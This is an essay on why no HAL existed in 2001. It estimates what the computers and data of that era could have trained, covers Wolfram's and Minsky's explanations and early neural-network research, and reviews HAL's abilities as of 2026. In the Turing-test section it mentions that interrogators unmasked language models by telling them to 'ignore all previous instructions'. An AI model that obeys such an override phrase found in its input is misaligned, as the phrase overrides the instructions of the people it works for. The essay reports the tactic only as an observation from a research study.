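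The language models would have taken longer to train in practice, because training usually reaches a smaller share of a computer's peak speed than Linpack does. On Linpack, ASCI Red reached 73 per cent of its theoretical peak of 1.83 trillion operations a second, going by the figures in TOP500's *ASCI Red*. Meta reported using 38 to 43 per cent of its chips' peak speed when it trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At 40 per cent, ASCI Red would have needed more than 13,000 years to train GPT-3.

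Memory was another obstacle. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* lists 9,216 processors and 596 gigabytes of memory for ASCI Red, or about 65 megabytes per processor. For each weight in a model, a computer usually has to store the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages during training, which take about 16 bytes in all. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would therefore have needed 2.8 terabytes, almost five times what ASCI Red had.

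The processors would also have had to exchange their results constantly. According to the same overview, up to 51 gigabytes a second could pass between the two halves of the machine. A single Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used for training since 2023, can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the chips connected to it.

ASCI Red ran for nine years, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. At its November 1997 speed, it would have performed about 4 × 10²⁰ operations in that time, and a 1999 upgrade nearly doubled its speed. Even if it had spent all nine years training GPT-3, it would have completed less than a three-hundredth of the work.

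A government could have bought more machines. Moravec puts the price of the largest computers of 1998 at tens of millions of dollars each, so a thousand would have cost tens of billions, roughly on the scale of the Apollo programme. If engineers had found a way to make them work as one, the thousand computers could have trained GPT-3 in about ten years and GPT-4 in about 600. In 1974 Moravec had considered an Apollo-sized project to connect a million microprocessors within ten years for a few billion dollars. The resulting computer would have reached 10¹² operations a second, which he then believed was enough for human-level AI. By his 1998 estimate, it would have been a hundred times too slow even to run such an AI.

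### How much better methods help

The comparison so far understates what the computers of 2001 could have done, because it assumes the methods that developers used when they first trained each system. Someone in 2001 with the knowledge of 2026 could have trained each one with much less computing.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 researchers could train a vision network to AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computing than in 2012. With the 2019 methods, ASCI Red could have trained such a network in about three hours.

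Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made a similar estimate for text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to the results of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the data were compatible with anything from five months to fourteen. If that trend has continued since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, there have been more than nine halvings, and matching GPT-3 now takes about 700 times less computing. On a machine that performs 10¹² operations a second, the 10,000 years would shrink to about 14. Halving times of five to fourteen months would give anything from three months to more than 200 years.

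Halving the computation needed for GPT-4 every eight months since 2023 reduces it by a factor of about 40, which still leaves some 15,000 years. The fastest computer of 2001, IBM's ASCI White, reached 7.2 trillion operations a second and would have taken about 2,000 years. The 500 fastest computers in November 2001 had a combined speed of about 135 trillion operations a second and would have needed more than a century, even if no efficiency were lost in combining them.

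These reductions are probably too generous for the computers of 2001. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without many of the improvements of the past decade. The eight-month trend implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold on small models. Most of the rest came from the change to transformers, which save more the larger the model is. A laboratory in 2001 could have trained only small models, so it would have gained the least from what researchers have learned since.

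Retraining GPT-2 is a more direct test. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, reported that his program nanochat had matched the largest GPT-2 on a broad set of tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips. OpenAI had needed a week on 32 of Google's specialised chips in 2019. At their theoretical peak, Karpathy's chips could have performed 9 × 10¹⁹ operations in three hours, about 28 times fewer than OpenAI's could have performed in a week. The eight-month trend predicts a saving of more than a thousandfold, so this result supports Gundlach and colleagues.

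Even a 28-fold saving changes the answer for 2001. A machine performing 10¹² operations a second would complete 9 × 10¹⁹ in less than three years, and ASCI White would have taken about five months. A smaller model would have needed less computing. Since 2024 volunteers have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a fixed accuracy on web text. The first entry took 45 minutes on eight H100s, and by 2025 the record was under three minutes. The record run used at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about two and a half weeks at 10¹² a second.

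So a well-funded laboratory with today's knowledge could probably have built GPT-2 by 2001, and it would have been a sensation. The largest GPT-2 writes fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, and it did better on the Winograd sentences than the system of rules and web searches. But it also contradicts itself within a page and is unreliable on facts and plans, so nobody could have put it in charge of a spaceship.

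Part of Karpathy's saving would not have been possible in 2001. He trained on text selected by a filter that favours educational pages, and the filter's developers had built it using page ratings from Llama 3, a much larger language model. A laboratory without such a model would have had to pay people to rate the pages, or train for longer on worse text.

### Running a finished model

Moravec anticipated one way around the shortage. He pointed out that what one robot learns, unlike what an animal learns, can be copied to every other robot. Manufacturers could therefore train programs on computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside their robots, and ship each robot fully trained. Language models work this way today. The question is then what the computers of 2001 could have done with a model that someone else had already trained.

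ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, could probably have run GPT-3, although training the model would have taken it 10,000 years. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations per weight, which is 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3. At 10¹² operations a second, ASCI Red could have produced nearly three tokens a second, or about two words, which is only slightly slower than people speak. The weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and would have fitted into its memory. In practice it would have been slower, because its processors would have spent much of their time fetching weights and passing results to one another.

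Models have also become better for their size. In 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which scores well above GPT-3 on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. ASCI Red, running at full speed, could have produced about 60 tokens a second with it, enough to talk to a whole crew. But Meta trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3, and by the formula above this took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3. Developers make small models good partly by training them for longer, which shifts computation from running the model to training it.

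An ordinary computer of the time could do much less. In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI models on everyday hardware, installed several language models on a Windows 98 PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. A model with 260,000 weights produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million produced about one. These two can write simple children's stories and little else. A version of Llama with a billion weights, which can hold a basic conversation, needed almost two minutes per token, so a sentence of a dozen words would have taken more than twenty minutes.

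The demonstration only concerns running a model, though people sometimes take it as proof that modern AI was possible on the PCs of the 1990s. The two small models were trained on TinyStories, a collection of millions of short stories that Microsoft researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write in a small child's vocabulary. The PC could run these models only because much larger computers had first produced both their weights and their training data.

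### Pictures, speech and text

Labelled pictures were scarce in 2001. One of the most widely used collections, MNIST, contained 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, selected from the 14 million in ImageNet. Unlabelled pictures were already plentiful in 2001. *Accessibility of Information on the Web* (Lawrence and Giles, 1999) estimated that the public web held about 180 million images.

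The labels were missing, but people could have produced them by hand. If three people looked at each picture for ten seconds, labelling 1.2 million pictures would take 10,000 hours, or about five person-years. Even if they had to reject ten pictures for every one they kept, the total would be under 60 person-years, less than Cyc had used by 1995. ImageNet's makers found their labellers through an online marketplace that opened only in 2005, but a company or government could have hired people directly. An AlexNet was therefore possible by 2001 in terms of both computing and data.

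Speech data would have been harder to obtain. Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations from the early 1990s, runs to about 260 hours. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper in 2022 on 680,000 hours, most of it from the web, where people had posted recordings with transcripts. Broadcasters had large archives in 2001, and television programmes captioned for deaf viewers would have supplied both sound and text, though somebody would have had to digitise them first.

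Far more text existed than researchers were using. The British National Corpus, completed in 1994, has 100 million words and was among the largest carefully assembled collections of its day. Lawrence and Giles estimated that in February 1999 the public web had 800 million pages and about 6 terabytes of text, excluding formatting codes. At four bytes per token, that is 1.5 trillion tokens, five times as many as GPT-3 processed. By the end of 2001 Google had also built an archive of conversation, with more than 700 million messages from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that went back twenty years.

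Much of that text would have been useless for training. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text for GPT-3 and kept 570 gigabytes, just over 1 per cent, after removing duplicates and poor pages. If the web of 1999 had been no better, filtering it as strictly would have left about 75 gigabytes, or 19 billion tokens. That is about twice the 40 gigabytes OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but far too little for GPT-3. Wikipedia, which developers prize as training text, started only in January 2001.

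Whether text or computing power would have run out first depends on how much training the computers could have done. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that, to make the best use of its computing power, a developer should train a model on about 20 tokens for each weight. In three years at its Linpack speed, ASCI White could have performed about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. By the formula for training computation, that would have been enough to train a model with 2.4 billion weights on 48 billion tokens of text. The web of 1999 contained thirty times that many tokens before filtering, but a filter as strict as OpenAI's would have left less than half the number needed. A slightly looser filter, newspaper archives and Usenet could have supplied the rest, and a model can also be trained on good text more than once.

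The text available by 2001 was therefore roughly enough for any model that the fastest computer then could have trained. The largest such model would have been somewhat larger than GPT-2. Training GPT-3 as OpenAI did in 2020 would have taken more than 400 times as much computing.

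## Was the missing piece an idea or an effort that could have come sooner?

The fastest computers of 2001 could have trained a model like GPT-2, but OpenAI did not release GPT-2 until 2019. In 2001 nobody knew how to build it, and hardly anyone was trying. Two contributors to *HAL's Legacy* had already given similar reasons for HAL's absence. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica, thought a basic idea was missing, and Marvin Minsky thought researchers had abandoned the right problems.

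### Wolfram's accident

In *Computers, Science, and Extraterrestrials*, Stork (1996) asked Wolfram why there was no HAL on the eve of its birthday. Wolfram called it a historical accident. He said machines would think in "perhaps ten years from now, perhaps twenty-five" (2006 to 2021), and that people would then look back and see that the computers of the 1990s had enough speed and memory and lacked only the key idea.

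He thought the field had started well by trying simple neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s. In his view, they failed mainly because thinking requires knowledge, and the computers had almost no memory to store it in. By the time any serious computer could store an encyclopedia, researchers had turned to imitating particular features of thought. They assumed that anything more fundamental was too difficult, and a proposal to attempt it would have seemed too eccentric to get funding.

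At Cyberfest, a few weeks after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep, Wolfram supported this with examples. He said that after the first cloning experiments failed, biologists came to treat cloning as impossible and almost nobody tried it. It then turned out to be easy, and could have been done twenty or thirty years earlier. People had also worn glasses for hundreds of years before anyone put two lenses together to make a telescope. He thought the obvious discoveries usually follow a new technology within five or ten years, while the rest, which he called "stragglers", are made only once someone believes they are possible.

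Wolfram's examples are weaker than he made them sound. Biologists had cloned frogs in the 1950s, and in 1984 James McGrath and Davor Solter, after failing with mice, declared that cloning mammals by simply transferring a cell nucleus was biologically impossible. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and her makers first had to learn to put the donor cells into a resting state. So people had tried to clone mammals but lacked a technique, although the 1984 verdict probably discouraged others. The telescope appeared in 1608, during Kepler's lifetime, not nearly a century after him as Wolfram said, and Kepler published an improved design three years later. The historian Rolf Willach has argued that earlier spectacle lenses were too uneven for a good telescope. If so, equipment partly explains why the telescope didn't come sooner.

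His choice of examples is also a problem, because his list includes only things that eventually turned out to be feasible and would exclude impossible ones, such as perpetual motion machines. The list therefore shows that long, unnecessary delays occur, but not how common they are among things that people have given up on.

Wolfram guessed that the missing idea had to do with simple programs, such as the cellular automata he had studied since the early 1980s. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each black or white, for example. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Some very short rules produce very complex patterns, and some can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Wolfram thought that thinking might arise from simple rules as vortices in a fluid arise from the motion of molecules.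 On this view, researchers who tried to program the visible features of thought were like physicists trying to write rules for vortices rather than for molecules.

The comparison gives a reason to look for simple components but doesn't help find the right ones. If a cellular automaton can run any program, it can run HAL's, but somebody still has to find that program. Wolfram had no method for this. He told Stork that he had been working on intelligent machines for about twenty years and hinted that he might have something to announce in 2001.

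### Minsky's complaint

In *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky blamed unfinished work rather than a single missing insight. He argued that early successes had made his colleagues overconfident, so they moved on to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition before finishing work on the general principles of learning and reasoning.

He returned to the question in March 2001, in a talk to game programmers that became known as *It's 2001. Where Is HAL?* According to Dybsand (2001), in *Game Developers Conference 2001*, his main answer was that nobody had worked out how to program common-sense reasoning. He advised his listeners to use each method for what it did best: neural networks for association, rules for logic, and genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by random mutation and selection, for optimisation. He had made the same case in *Future of AI Technology* (1992), arguing that a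 versatile machine needs several ways of representing knowledge because no single method works well for every problem. But he told the programmers that learning with lists of numbers was a dead end.

Much of Minsky's evidence came from counting researchers. When Featherly (2001) interviewed him in August 2001 for *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense*, he was trying to organise a conference of about 20 people on common-sense reasoning and could not find that many. He said the rest of the field was following "about 10 fads", including neural networks, genetic algorithms and mathematical logic. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, he contrasted the few researchers working on common sense with perhaps a hundred thousand people writing specialised programs. Around the early 2010s, he told Web of Stories that only 20 or 30 people had support for such work. His forecast of "between three and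 300 years" depended partly on how many people would join them.

In a May 2003 Usenet post, Minsky explained what he thought was wrong with each fad. Logic was too precise to allow reasoning by analogy, which he considered central to human thought. Robot builders mostly wasted their students' time on loose joints and bad connections. "Baby machines", which were supposed to learn everything from experience, started with inadequate ways of learning, and he compared them to a cat, which no one can teach algebra. Neural networks had solved interesting problems but could not examine what they had done and change their approach. He had been more even-handed in an earlier paper, *Logical vs. Analogical*, where he wrote that networks learned a little without becoming smart, while symbolic systems were clever from the start but had no common sense.

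Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997, agreed with much of this. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that he dated the trouble to the 1980s. He blamed early attempts to sell AI products, the loss of funding after the Cold War and, above all, the division of the field into specialities that each focused on one mechanism. The loss of funding came too late to have started a decline in the 1980s, though it may have prolonged one.

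The head-counts show that few people were doing the work Minsky wanted, but not that more people would have succeeded. Herbert Simon predicted in 1958 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, and Minsky told Featherly that Simon was wrong only about how many people would work on it. Campbell's figures suggest otherwise, because chess programs improved by a regular amount with each increase in computer speed, and more programmers in 1968 could not have given Simon a machine as fast as Deep Blue. The one large effort of the kind Minsky favoured was Cyc, and Minsky himself said it could not compete with a child of two or three.

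He was right that expert work on narrow problems would not produce HAL. But the progress he hoped for came largely from one of the approaches he considered fads, and from machines that learn with lists of numbers. He also thought designers had to build in the ability to check one's own reasoning, yet it appeared to some degree when DeepSeek rewarded a language model for correct answers.

### What researchers on learning had by 2001

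Wolfram said in 1997 that nobody serious was trying to build a thinking machine. Few people would have said they were, but a small community was developing the methods that later language models use.

The most important was backpropagation. In a network with several layers, the error appears at the output, and the trainer needs to know how much each earlier weight contributed to it. Suppose that a weight w affects a unit h, which affects the output y, which determines the error E. By the chain rule of calculus,

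dE/dw = dE/dy × dy/dh × dh/dw

If the three factors are 3, 0.5 and 2, a small increase in w raises the error by three times that amount, so the trainer should reduce w. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back layer by layer, reusing each result, so one backward pass covers every weight. Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks a few years later. It became popular in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train a network on the relationships in two family trees.

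In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postal codes. By the late 1990s a successor, LeNet-5, was reading millions of cheques a day with about 60,000 weights. AlexNet, which astonished vision researchers in 2012, was the same kind of network with about 60 million weights.

Text and speech posed another problem, because a network that reads a sequence step by step has to send its corrections back through all the steps. If each step multiplies a correction by 0.9, only about 0.003 percent of it remains after a hundred steps, and the network can't learn from anything that far back. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, long short-term memory, or LSTM. It adds memory cells that carry their contents forward unchanged, and trained gates that control what enters and leaves them. In their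 tests, LSTM networks connected events a thousand steps apart. Google was using them for speech recognition and translation nearly twenty years later.

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal came closest to a modern language model. Their network, presented in 2000 and described more fully in 2003, represented each word as a list of learned numbers and predicted the next word from the few before it. They trained it on about 14 million words of news; GPT-3 later processed about 20,000 times as much text. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors, and the network improved on the best counting method by about 8 per cent on the standard measure.

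### A billion words

Researchers in 2001 also had evidence that they were using too little data. Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft wanted to improve a grammar checker and wondered whether to invest in better algorithms or more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tested this on pairs of words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". They hid the word in each sentence and had a program choose between the two from the surrounding words. Nobody had to label the examples, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer.

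Earlier work on this task had used up to a million words of training text. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They trained four standard learning programs on larger and larger portions of this collection, tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal that were not in the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

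All four programs kept improving up to a billion words. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew by the same factor. For two of the word pairs, the paper gives exact figures:

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| 1 billion words | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The thousandfold increase removed about two-thirds of the errors in the first pair and nearly half of those in the second.

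A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (Banko and Brill, 2001), compared five programs. The worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. One program, which did little more than count which word had most often appeared between the same two neighbours, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The choice of algorithm still mattered, but researchers could not tell from experiments on small collections which algorithm was better. They had been running such experiments for years, and the average training collection at a workshop on very large collections had not grown between 1995 and 2000.

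Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one program still made after a billion words. More text could perhaps have corrected 57 per cent of them. It would not have helped with another 42 per cent, which came from sentences such as "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words are not enough to choose correctly. For those, the program would have needed to use more distant words or understand the meaning. A year later Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words did not give stable estimates of how often some words occur, and concluded that researchers still had to attend to their statistical models.

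Banko and Brill thought large amounts of training data would be expensive for most tasks. They estimated that labelling the parts of speech in a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, less than a third of what Cyc had cost by then. They tried letting programs label new text, but accuracy rose slightly and then fell. They regarded free labels as a lucky feature of their own task, but Bengio's task of predicting the next word had them too.

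### Which ideas were missing

Some of what separates these systems from GPT-3 is a matter of size. The table covers the rest.

| Part of a current language model | State of the idea in 2001 | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Training many layers | Backpropagation, in common use | Many refinements that make deep networks easier to train |
| Predicting the next word with a neural network | Demonstrated on small collections | Trained on much of the web |
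| Using distant words | LSTM, one step at a time | Attention (2014) and the transformer (2017) |
| One model for many tasks | Only theoretical arguments | Demonstrated from 2018 to 2020 |
| Training on people's preferences | Reinforcement learning from other rewards | Applied to written text from 2019 |
| Forecasting the gains from scale | Learning curves for more text | Laws that also cover model size and computing |

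Attention is the best candidate for an idea that was missing, though something close to it already existed. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber described networks in which one part rapidly rewrites the weights of another. In 2021 his group showed that this is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention, but nobody had used it on language at any significant scale.

Few people expected that word prediction could lead to general ability, but Matt Mahoney published the idea in 1999. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a machine that could judge the probability of any text as well as people do could pass the Turing test, because it would only have to choose its replies with the same probabilities a person would. However, he had no way to build such a machine.

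Doubts about neural networks did hold some of this work back. Minsky built a neural network in 1951 but later helped turn researchers away from the approach. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single trained layer cannot solve certain simple problems, and they guessed that adding layers would not help much. Historians disagree about how much damage the book did, but funding for neural networks was scarce in the 1970s. Interest revived in the late 1980s and then faded again, and in the early 2000s Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had trouble interesting other researchers in neural networks.

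Money for ambitious AI existed. Between 1982 and 1992, Japan's government spent about 50 billion yen on its Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logical reasoning. Confidence in AI had fallen by the end of the century. Minsky, who had been so confident in 1967, was by 1982 calling the problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken" (American Heritage, 2001). A sponsor who believed in learning from data could have paid for much larger experiments than anyone ran. When Banko and Brill gathered their billion words, more than 500 billion were already online, by some estimates.

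### What Wolfram has said since

*Learning about the Future from 2001* (Wolfram, 2018), an essay for the film's fiftieth anniversary, recalls how low expectations were at Cyberfest, where almost nobody would even mention general AI. By his own account, Wolfram had tried neural networks, among other schemes, in the early 1980s as a way to match approximate patterns, but he never found an experiment simple enough to have a clear definition of success. He simplified these systems, arrived at cellular automata, and set AI aside to study them. Wolfram thought the field had missed a basic idea, but he had already tried neural networks, the approach that later worked, and left them for the approach he recommended in 1996.

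Wolfram called the success of neural networks on images in 2012 a surprise. He attributed it to developers giving the networks millions or billions of examples and "huge amounts of CPU time", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the standard computers of 1997 were fast enough. He also doubted that one giant network trained "for all aspects of life" was a good way to build a HAL, because a computer can calculate a spacecraft's course exactly instead of learning it from examples. GPT-3 appeared two years after he wrote this and showed how much a single network could do. His point about calculation still holds, and developers now commonly let language models call other programs to do arithmetic.

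In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), Wolfram concluded that human language must be simpler and more regular than people had supposed, since a neural network could capture so much of it. He suggested that writing an essay takes less computation than everyone had assumed. Elsewhere that year, he recalled that a neural network he programmed in 1983 did nothing interesting. He attributed the improvement since then to computers about a million times faster, billions of web pages and a series of engineering innovations. Unlike his 1997 explanation, this one credits equipment and data as well as ideas.

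Part of his original guess has held up well. A transformer repeats a few simple operations an enormous number of times, and nobody designs its behaviour feature by feature. His range of dates was also reasonable, since 2021 falls between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the simple components had to be trained on a vast amount of text, which cellular automata did not provide, and the encyclopedia he thought would fit into any serious computer was far too little text. In 1996 a whole encyclopedia could fit on a compact disc of about 650 megabytes, whereas GPT-3's weights alone would fill more than 500 of those discs.

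### Can anyone test such claims?

Researchers can rerun parts of this history, but nobody can rerun the whole twentieth century with a different idea in 1985 or a thousand more researchers working on common sense.

One way to answer this is to try an old idea on newer machines. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland trained plain neural networks to recognise handwritten digits using ordinary backpropagation, an idea from 1986. They used large networks, many slightly distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards. Their error rate of 0.35 per cent was the best yet reported on that test. For this task at least, backpropagation was sound and had mostly lacked computing power.

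The opposite test applies newer ideas to an old problem. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it on a close substitute for the original images. He then cut its errors by about 60 per cent using methods from the following 33 years, without adding data or making the finished network slower. Further progress required more data and a larger network. The later ideas would therefore have been valuable in 1989, but the result would still have been a network that read postal codes.

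Several people discovered backpropagation independently between 1970 and 1986, which suggests that others would have found it if Rumelhart and his colleagues had not. This is some evidence against Wolfram's supposition that progress depended on one unusual person, because important ideas would then tend to have a single discoverer. Attention has fewer known precursors, so chance could have had more effect on when it was discovered.

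Minsky's claim is the hardest to test. He could blame the failure of any learning machine on poor design and the failure of Cyc on a shortage of people, and he never said how many people would have been enough. Wolfram's claim is easier to test because he said the computers of 1997 were adequate, and the estimates of training compute are strong evidence against that.

By the same estimates, a better idea could have saved only a limited amount of time. Titan, an American supercomputer that was the world's fastest in November 2012, performed 1.76 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on the Linpack test. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken about six and a half months. If someone had invented the transformer early and persuaded a government to lend such a machine, GPT-3 could have appeared about seven years sooner than it did, which is still more than a decade after 2001.

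## Which of HAL's abilities do machines have in 2026?

Machines now match or surpass people at most of the separate skills that the 1997 forecasters discussed. The table lists each forecast with the first test on which a machine did about as well as people. Most of these tests were easier than the corresponding scenes in the film.

| Ability | Forecast in 1997 | First result near human level | Test | Position in 2026 |
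|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Already better than all but about a dozen people | May 1997 | Match against the world champion | Far beyond any person |
| Speech recognition | 2001 | 2016 to 2017 | Transcribing telephone calls | In everyday use, less accurate for some accents |
| Synthetic speech | 2002 | 2017 | Listeners' ratings of single sentences | Often hard to tell from a recording |
| Lipreading | The gist by 2007, or never (Clarke) | 2016 | Television clips, against a professional | Better than professionals on clear video |
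| Describing a scene | Among the last tasks to fall | 2020 | Automatic scoring of short captions | Detailed, with mistakes about positions |
| Conversation | Understanding of language by 2007 to 2027 | 2025 | Five-minute Turing test | Passes at 15 minutes, untested over months |

### Chess, speech and lipreading

In May 1997, four months after HAL's fictional birthday, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. IBM had roughly doubled the machine's speed since their first match, to about 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on phones later became stronger than any human player, but they do not adapt their play to a particular opponent, as HAL does. In 2020 researchers at Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft presented Maia, a neural network trained on millions of online games between people. It predicts the move a player of a given strength will make, and it was right about half the time.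 A program like Maia could choose HAL's trap because it can estimate whether Poole will see it.

Dictation programs arrived sooner than forecast. Kurzweil and Baker had told Garfinkel that programs for continuous speech were two or three years away, but Baker's company began selling one in June 1997. Users first had to read aloud to it so that it could adjust to their voices. Programs could not follow a conversation between strangers until almost twenty years later.

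Researchers score such transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported a rate of 5.8 per cent on a standard set of Switchboard telephone calls, against 5.9 per cent for professional transcribers. IBM then hired transcribers who checked their work more carefully and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, which Microsoft's next system matched in August 2017. Those calls were between strangers discussing an assigned topic. On more casual conversations between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3 per cent, against 6.8 per cent for people. Error rates also varied with accent. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' recognisers and found average error rates of 35 per cent for Black Americans and 19 per cent for white ones.

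The actor Douglas Rain voiced HAL, reading the script in a day and a half. Garfinkel expected machines to sound natural by 2002. In December 2017 Google presented Tacotron 2, a network trained on about 25 hours of one woman's speech. Listeners rated its sentences 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, and recordings of the woman 4.58. Kim Silverman of Apple had argued that a machine must understand a sentence to say it naturally. Tacotron 2 learned only which sounds go with which spellings in context, and for single sentences that was nearly enough to sound natural. Silverman's argument applies better to long conversations, where the right emphasis depends on what the listener already knows.

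Machines surpassed specialists at lipreading before they could hold a sensible conversation. In 2016 researchers at Oxford and DeepMind trained a network on thousands of hours of BBC television and tested it on silent clips. It got 50 per cent of the words wrong, compared with 74 per cent for a professional lipreader, even excluding clips the lipreader declined to attempt. By 2023 a Google network had an error rate of 12.8 per cent on recorded TED talks, in which speakers mostly face the camera and pronounce their words clearly. HAL sees Bowman and Poole from the side and through a window, which makes lipreading harder. Still, Clarke was wrong that the image of a mouth contains too little information, at least if the machine also uses patterns in which words tend to follow one another.

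### Scenes, and the order in which the skills arrived

Stork expected machines to describe arbitrary scenes only after researchers had solved vision and language separately. Neural networks were writing passable captions by late 2014, when researchers were still far from solving either problem. In a 2015 contest, judges rated about 27 per cent of the best program's captions as good as a person's or better, compared with 64 per cent when another person wrote the captions. In 2020 a Microsoft system scored slightly above people on photographs of objects absent from its captioned training pictures. The score mainly measured overlap with human-written captions, so it rewarded conventional wording as well as accuracy. Since 2023, general language models that accept images have been able to describe a crowded railway station at length and answer questions about it, although they still make mistakes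 about where things are.

The skills that forecasters expected soonest were the furthest behind schedule. Speech recognition at HAL's level and natural synthetic speech both arrived about fifteen years late, and lipreading arrived about nine years late. Garfinkel predicted that language understanding would take ten to thirty years, and the evidence for it now falls within that range. Scene description, which Stork expected to be among the last to arrive, came within a few years of speech recognition.

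This order makes sense if neural networks were responsible for most of the progress. Stork ranked the skills by how hard they were to specify, which was a good guide while programmers had to specify them. Neural networks removed that requirement, and progress then depended mainly on data and computing power. Captioned photographs, subtitled television and ordinary text all became plentiful in the same decade.

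### The Turing test

The best-controlled evidence on conversation comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose first results circulated in 2025. In each round, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both tried to seem human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from a website for paid research volunteers. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human partner.

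The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models played with two kinds of instructions. The minimal instructions were to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game. The persona instructions added that they should act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. All the machines delayed their replies by a time that depended on the length of the messages.

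| Machine | Instruction | Interrogators who took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

Interrogators who could not tell the machine from the human would judge the machine to be the human half the time. Inattentive interrogators would do the same, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine often enough to show that they were not simply guessing. In both groups, they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human more than half the time, so they picked it more often than they picked the actual human.

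Turing's forecast was less demanding: questioners would be right at most 70 per cent of the time. They were right 64 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the minimal instruction and no persona, so it met his standard overall, but it did not meet it among the students alone. This came about 25 years after the date he gave.

The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, which contained nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the person 59 per cent of the time and Llama 56 per cent of the time, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17 per cent.

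Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some correctly identified the human because that party did not know something. Typing nonsense or telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions worked best, but few people tried either. Benjamin Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and no longer its intelligence.

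HAL might well fail such a test because it speaks formally, knows nearly everything and introduces itself as a computer. The experiment shows that a machine can hold a casual conversation for 15 minutes, but it provides much less evidence about whether a machine can discuss a suspect antenna with two engineers for several days.

### Does one system do all of it?

A HAL-level machine has to combine these skills, and machines already combine many of them. In May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a single network that takes in text, sound and images and can answer a spoken question in about a third of a second. Earlier voice assistants used one program to transcribe speech, another to produce a reply and a third to speak it. The transcript left out the speaker's tone of voice, which a single network can use, as HAL does when it hears that Bowman is upset.

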